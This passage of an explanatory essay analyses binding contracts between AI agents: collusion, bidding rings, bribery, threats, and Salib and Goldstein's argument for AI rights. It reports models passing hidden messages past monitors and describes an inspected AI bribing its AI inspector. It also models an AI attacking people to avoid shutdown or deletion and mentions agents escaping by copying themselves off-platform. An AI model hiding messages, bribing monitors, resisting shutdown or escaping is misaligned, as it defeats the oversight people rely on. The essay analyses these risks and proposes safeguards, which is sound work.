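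This offers little protection against collusion, though. With three or more firms, unilateral promises can support an equal share of the monopoly profit, for the same reason that they can support cooperation in larger groups. Even two firms can achieve this with a consent contract. If each agrees to make 7.5 units, each earns 112.5, and the best deviation gains about 14, so a payment of 15 is enough to deter it. Any remedy for a failed contract in a social dilemma, such as joint consent or a bondholder, also works for a failed cartel.

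### What disclosure and limits could do

Banning contracts between competitors would not end collusion, because algorithms can learn to collude without them. Hammond and colleagues report that price-setting software, which German gas stations began to adopt in 2017, raised margins by 28 percent where two stations competed. Learned collusion of this kind is harder to inspect than a contract, which has terms that people can read.

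Regulators would need to read the contracts because monitoring payments would not reveal them. In the Bertrand example, neither firm ever pays the 8, so a regulator that looked only at transfers would see two firms charging 6 and no payments between them. Disclosure rules would therefore have to cover promises, including those that never trigger a payment. A platform could also enforce only the contracts that agents register with it, which would make secret promises unenforceable on that platform.

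Agents could still make their deals elsewhere or hide them in ordinary messages. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4 passed a secret message to another model undetected 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the older GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, and the increase between them suggests that newer models may be better at this.

The terms may also look harmless, as with the rigged auctions. A term such as "Each of us pays 15 for exceeding 7.5 units" could protect a fish stock or raise prices. A workable rule might be to refuse contracts in which sellers in the same market pay one another according to prices, output or bids, unless a regulator has approved the purpose. Fishing quotas could still be allowed, but a regulator would have to review them.

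Limiting the size of payments is only a partial safeguard. With a cap of 3 in the Bertrand example, the two firms could share a profit of at most 6, which corresponds to a price of about 2.84. Customers would be much better off than at a price of 6. But harmful contracts don't necessarily need larger payments than useful ones, so a cap low enough to stop cartels would also stop some useful contracts. Allowing players to pay only for one another's actions, the restriction that worked in the two-donor game, wouldn't help customers, because each firm could promise to pay the other 8 for charging 6.

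### Bidding rings and bribes

A seller can lose out to its own customers in the same way. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies how users pay to get their transactions recorded. Each block has limited space, and the miner who assembles it takes the highest bids. Suppose a block has room for two of three users, A, B and C, who value a place at 5, 8 and 12. In an ordinary auction, B and C each bid just over 5 to keep A out.

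Now suppose C deploys a program first. If A and B commit to bidding almost nothing, C's program bids slightly more than they do, and A and B draw lots for the second place. If either refuses, C bids as usual. B agrees because it expects 4 from the lottery and only 3 from the auction, and A has nothing to lose by agreeing.

A could run the scheme too, by committing to bid just over 8 if the others refuse. That is more than a place is worth to A, but B would then lose its place and C would be left with 4. Both do better by giving A a place and drawing lots for the other. The average gains are roughly:

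| | Ordinary auction | C deploys first | A deploys first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Miner | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18.5 | 15 |

When C goes first, all three users gain at the miner's expense. When A goes first, C is also worse off than in the auction, and agrees only because refusing would be even worse.

The scheme works with many users if their valuations are close enough. With 150 users, 100 places and no minimum fee, it requires that no user values a place at more than about three times what the highest losing bidder would pay. The organizer can win over users who value a place more than that by guaranteeing them one, which is close to a bribe. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that users know one another's valuations and can deploy programs at negligible cost, so real attacks would be less straightforward. They also note that reputation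 or staked money, rather than a program, could back the threat. Users who object can defeat the scheme only if enough of them commit, before the organizer acts, not to take part.

Outright bribery can be just as cheap. Suppose three evaluators vote on whether a job meets its terms, and each earns 1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A provider who has done bad work promises 1.5 to any evaluator who votes to accept it and is outvoted. If the other two reject the work, an evaluator gets 1.5 by accepting and 1 by rejecting. If the other two accept it, the evaluator gets 1 by accepting and nothing by rejecting. If the other two split, either vote earns 1. Accepting is therefore weakly dominant, so all three accept and, since none is outvoted, the provider pays nothing. The sponsor in the second section made the same kind of free promise, but here the provider uses it to cheat.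 The bribe works only on evaluators who care only about money, but a platform might well have designed them that way.

The same weakness affects AI safety more directly. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to check another, and Hammond and colleagues point out that these rely on the two not cooperating. If the system under inspection can make binding promises, it can offer to reward the inspector for not reporting what it finds. The simplest precaution is to give inspectors no account that can receive payments and no power to sign agreements. This removes the easiest bribes, although the two systems might still trade something other than money.

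### Promises to pay and threats to harm

Jackson and Wilkie let players promise money but not threaten violence or theft. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the person who made it worse off, so many threats are empty unless a commitment device makes them binding, as in the earlier coin example.

Suppose Row is the only player who can propose a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Row takes 3 and leaves Column the 1 it would get without a deal. Suppose Row could also destroy 1 unit of Column's payoff by giving up 0.5 of its own. Column has no reason to fear this if Row is free to change its mind. But if Row can bind itself to do the damage whenever Column refuses, refusing leaves Column with nothing, and Row can demand all 4. Column still consents to this contract, so requiring consent protects people only if the other side can't first make refusal worse.

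Even the ability to keep a promise can help an extortionist. Hammond and colleagues observe that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can credibly commit to unlocking them afterward. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a program making a threat only needs to check whether the victim has deployed the exact program the attacker demanded. It doesn't need to work out what an arbitrary program will do, which no general method can.

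A platform might try to separate the two by enforcing payments and refusing to host programs that harm anyone. This would block Row's threat to destroy Column's payoff, but not Row's promise in Chicken to pay Column 20 for an outcome that the promise itself prevented. That promise worked as a threat even though it took the form of a payment. A better test is whether a commitment leaves its recipient worse off than if the other side had been unable to commit to anything. Row's promise left Column worse off by 2. Applying this test requires knowing the payoffs, so a platform would probably need simpler safeguards, such as requiring consent for every binding promise and a deposit for every payment.

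People can also use commitments to defend themselves, as a government does when it binds itself never to negotiate with kidnappers. This works if the kidnappers learn of the commitment in time. If both sides rush to commit first, they may end up with incompatible commitments that neither can withdraw.

Automatic execution makes such mistakes harder to correct. Hammond and colleagues recall that an American missile defense system shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to intervene but trusted the machine. An outcome-conditional contract that only moves money can do far less damage, and a court can order the money returned. A contract that automatically controls weapons, power supplies or medical equipment would need a human who is able to stop it and has time to do so.

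### Wealth, skill and the terms of a deal

Requiring deposits favors players who have money. If Row can deposit enough to back its threat in Chicken and Column can't, Row gets its preferred outcome every time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if Column can't afford the deposit for the 1.5 contract, it misses out on the gain of 1 that a wealthier player would get from signing.

More skilled agents can gain more from a contract than their partners. Under the veto procedure, the proposer takes the whole gain, so an agent quick enough to always propose first earns three times as much as its partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Knowing the other side's position also helps. GPT-4.1 negotiated more than twice as large a gain when it could see its partner's chips. Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation among agents may disadvantage people who are less able to use the technology.

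A platform can reduce this problem by choosing the proposer at random or splitting the gain equally by default, as already described. Neither remedy changes what each side would have without a deal, so an agent that badly needs an agreement will still accept worse terms than one that can do without it.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma between people and AI

The agents discussed so far act on behalf of people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider contracts between people and AI systems that pursue their own goals. They propose that the law let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them, as corporations can. They argue that these rights would make people safer, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

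The argument concerns systems whose goals partly conflict with people's, that can reason strategically, and that have moderate power. People can simply switch off a weaker system, which is where Salib and Goldstein place today's AI. An overwhelmingly strong system might have no need to bargain. In between, each side can attack the other or ignore it. The human payoff comes first:

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
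|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Humans attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

A human attack can mean shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Both are meant to be permanent, since a partial attack invites retaliation. The payoffs rest on four assumptions: a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, attacks destroy some of those resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one does.

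Under current law, AI companies own their systems and may delete them at will. A company has good reason to replace a system that uses computing time for its own goals. The company gets the benefit of replacing it, but everyone bears the risk that the AI will retaliate. Threatening the AI with further penalties does not deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

By the earlier arithmetic, a contract requiring a lone attacker to pay its victim more than 2,000 would make peace the dominant strategy. Salib and Goldstein rule this out because the contract would be too large for ordinary courts to enforce, and nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack.

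They also consider protecting AI systems from only the worst treatment, such as deletion. In their model, people still exploit the AI but treat it better, which moves 1,500 from people to the AI if it obeys. People then get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. This works only if the amount moved is between 1,000 and 2,000. If a side that attacked alone got 3,999 instead of 5,000, no amount would satisfy both sides. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, because people could gain by breaking it later.

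### Trade in place of a peace treaty

The proposed alternative is ordinary trade. People might give an AI system computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a disease. Each contract is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. The system also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. Although no contract forbids an attack, attacking would end all future trade and the gains from it.

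A simplified calculation shows how this changes the game. Suppose lasting peace brings each side a further g from trade, and an attack by either side ends it. Against a peaceful opponent, staying peaceful is now worth 3,000 + g, which beats 5,000 once g exceeds 2,000. Against an attacker, it is still better to attack and get 1,000 than to get nothing. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium, and each side has to believe that the other is likely enough to stay peaceful. The required probability is 1,000/(g − 1,000):

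| Gain from trade (g) | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required probability of peace | 100% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from trade to be astronomical, which would put the world far to the right of this table. The total value of trade to each side depends heavily on its patience. Trade worth 100 a year adds up to 2,000 for a side that values each year at 95 percent of the one before, but only 1,000 for a side that values it at 90 percent.

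They acknowledge that their results depend on the payoffs, and that the starting point might instead be a game like the Stag Hunt, where the two sides would mainly need reassurance, or Chicken, where binding promises can work as threats. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these problems to solve.

Treating humanity as one player is a bigger simplification. Salib and Goldstein defend treating AI systems as one player because copies with identical goals might act together, but companies and governments don't act together. Everyone shares the gains from peace, while a single company can profit from seizing or deleting an AI system. The law would therefore have to restrain the systems' owners as well as permit trade.

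It is also unclear what people could offer AI systems in trade. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. For example, an AI system that could earn 100 in an hour of research gains by paying a person 20 for a task that would take the system an hour. This argument is sound, but it shows only that some trade is worthwhile. Keeping the peace requires the AI to gain more from trade than it could by taking everything people own. If human work became almost worthless to the AI, trade would continue only until it could gain more by attacking.

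A shift in power toward the AI could bring that point closer. If its payoff from a successful attack grew from 5,000 to 9,000, trade worth 3,000 would no longer deter it. People who saw this coming would have reason to attack first. Hammond and colleagues draw a parallel with the theory that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because Russia was growing stronger and couldn't credibly promise not to use its strength. Owning property could speed up the shift, since an AI system with money can buy computing power, hire people and bribe the systems that watch it.

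Identity binding instead keeps a person or company as the legal party behind every agent, so the agent accumulates no wealth of its own. But an agent whose earnings all go to its user also has nothing to lose from a conflict. Salib and Goldstein see this as a reason to grant AI systems rights first, because they would then have something to lose if they broke any duties the law added later. They don't regard the rights as a complete solution.

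### Failures that payment cannot reach

Poor detection and indifference to money each raise the payment needed to deter a defector, and the two effects multiply. If others detect a defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma with probability q, and the agent values each unit of money at m units of what it wants, the payment has to exceed 1/(qm). If q or m is zero, no payment is large enough. For example, m is zero for an agent that cares only about finishing its task and doesn't need money to do so.

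Escape has the same effect as a q of zero. If an agent copies itself to a computer outside the platform's reach, the platform can't collect the agent's debts. Users can also defeat some commitment devices without the agent's help. Chan and colleagues give the example of a device that alters an agent so that it must carry out a promised action. The user can shut the agent down before it acts.

Contracts also don't prevent agents from faithfully serving a bad purpose. Two agents working for fraudsters can sign a fair contract and keep it, and their cooperation can make the fraud more effective. Chan and colleagues suggest other tools for misuse and misalignment, including oversight layers, which let someone review or reject an agent's actions, and rollbacks, which undo them. Rollbacks would be useful when an agent misunderstands its user and commits money to the wrong project, or when an attacker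 hijacks it and signs on its behalf. But rollbacks can also undermine contracts. If Column can defect and then recover the 1.5 by calling the contract a mistake, the contract no longer deters it, so somebody other than Column has to decide what counts as a mistake.

Finally, agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model had anything to gain by blocking the ambulance, so they needed to agree on which side to pull over to, and paying them to yield would not have helped.
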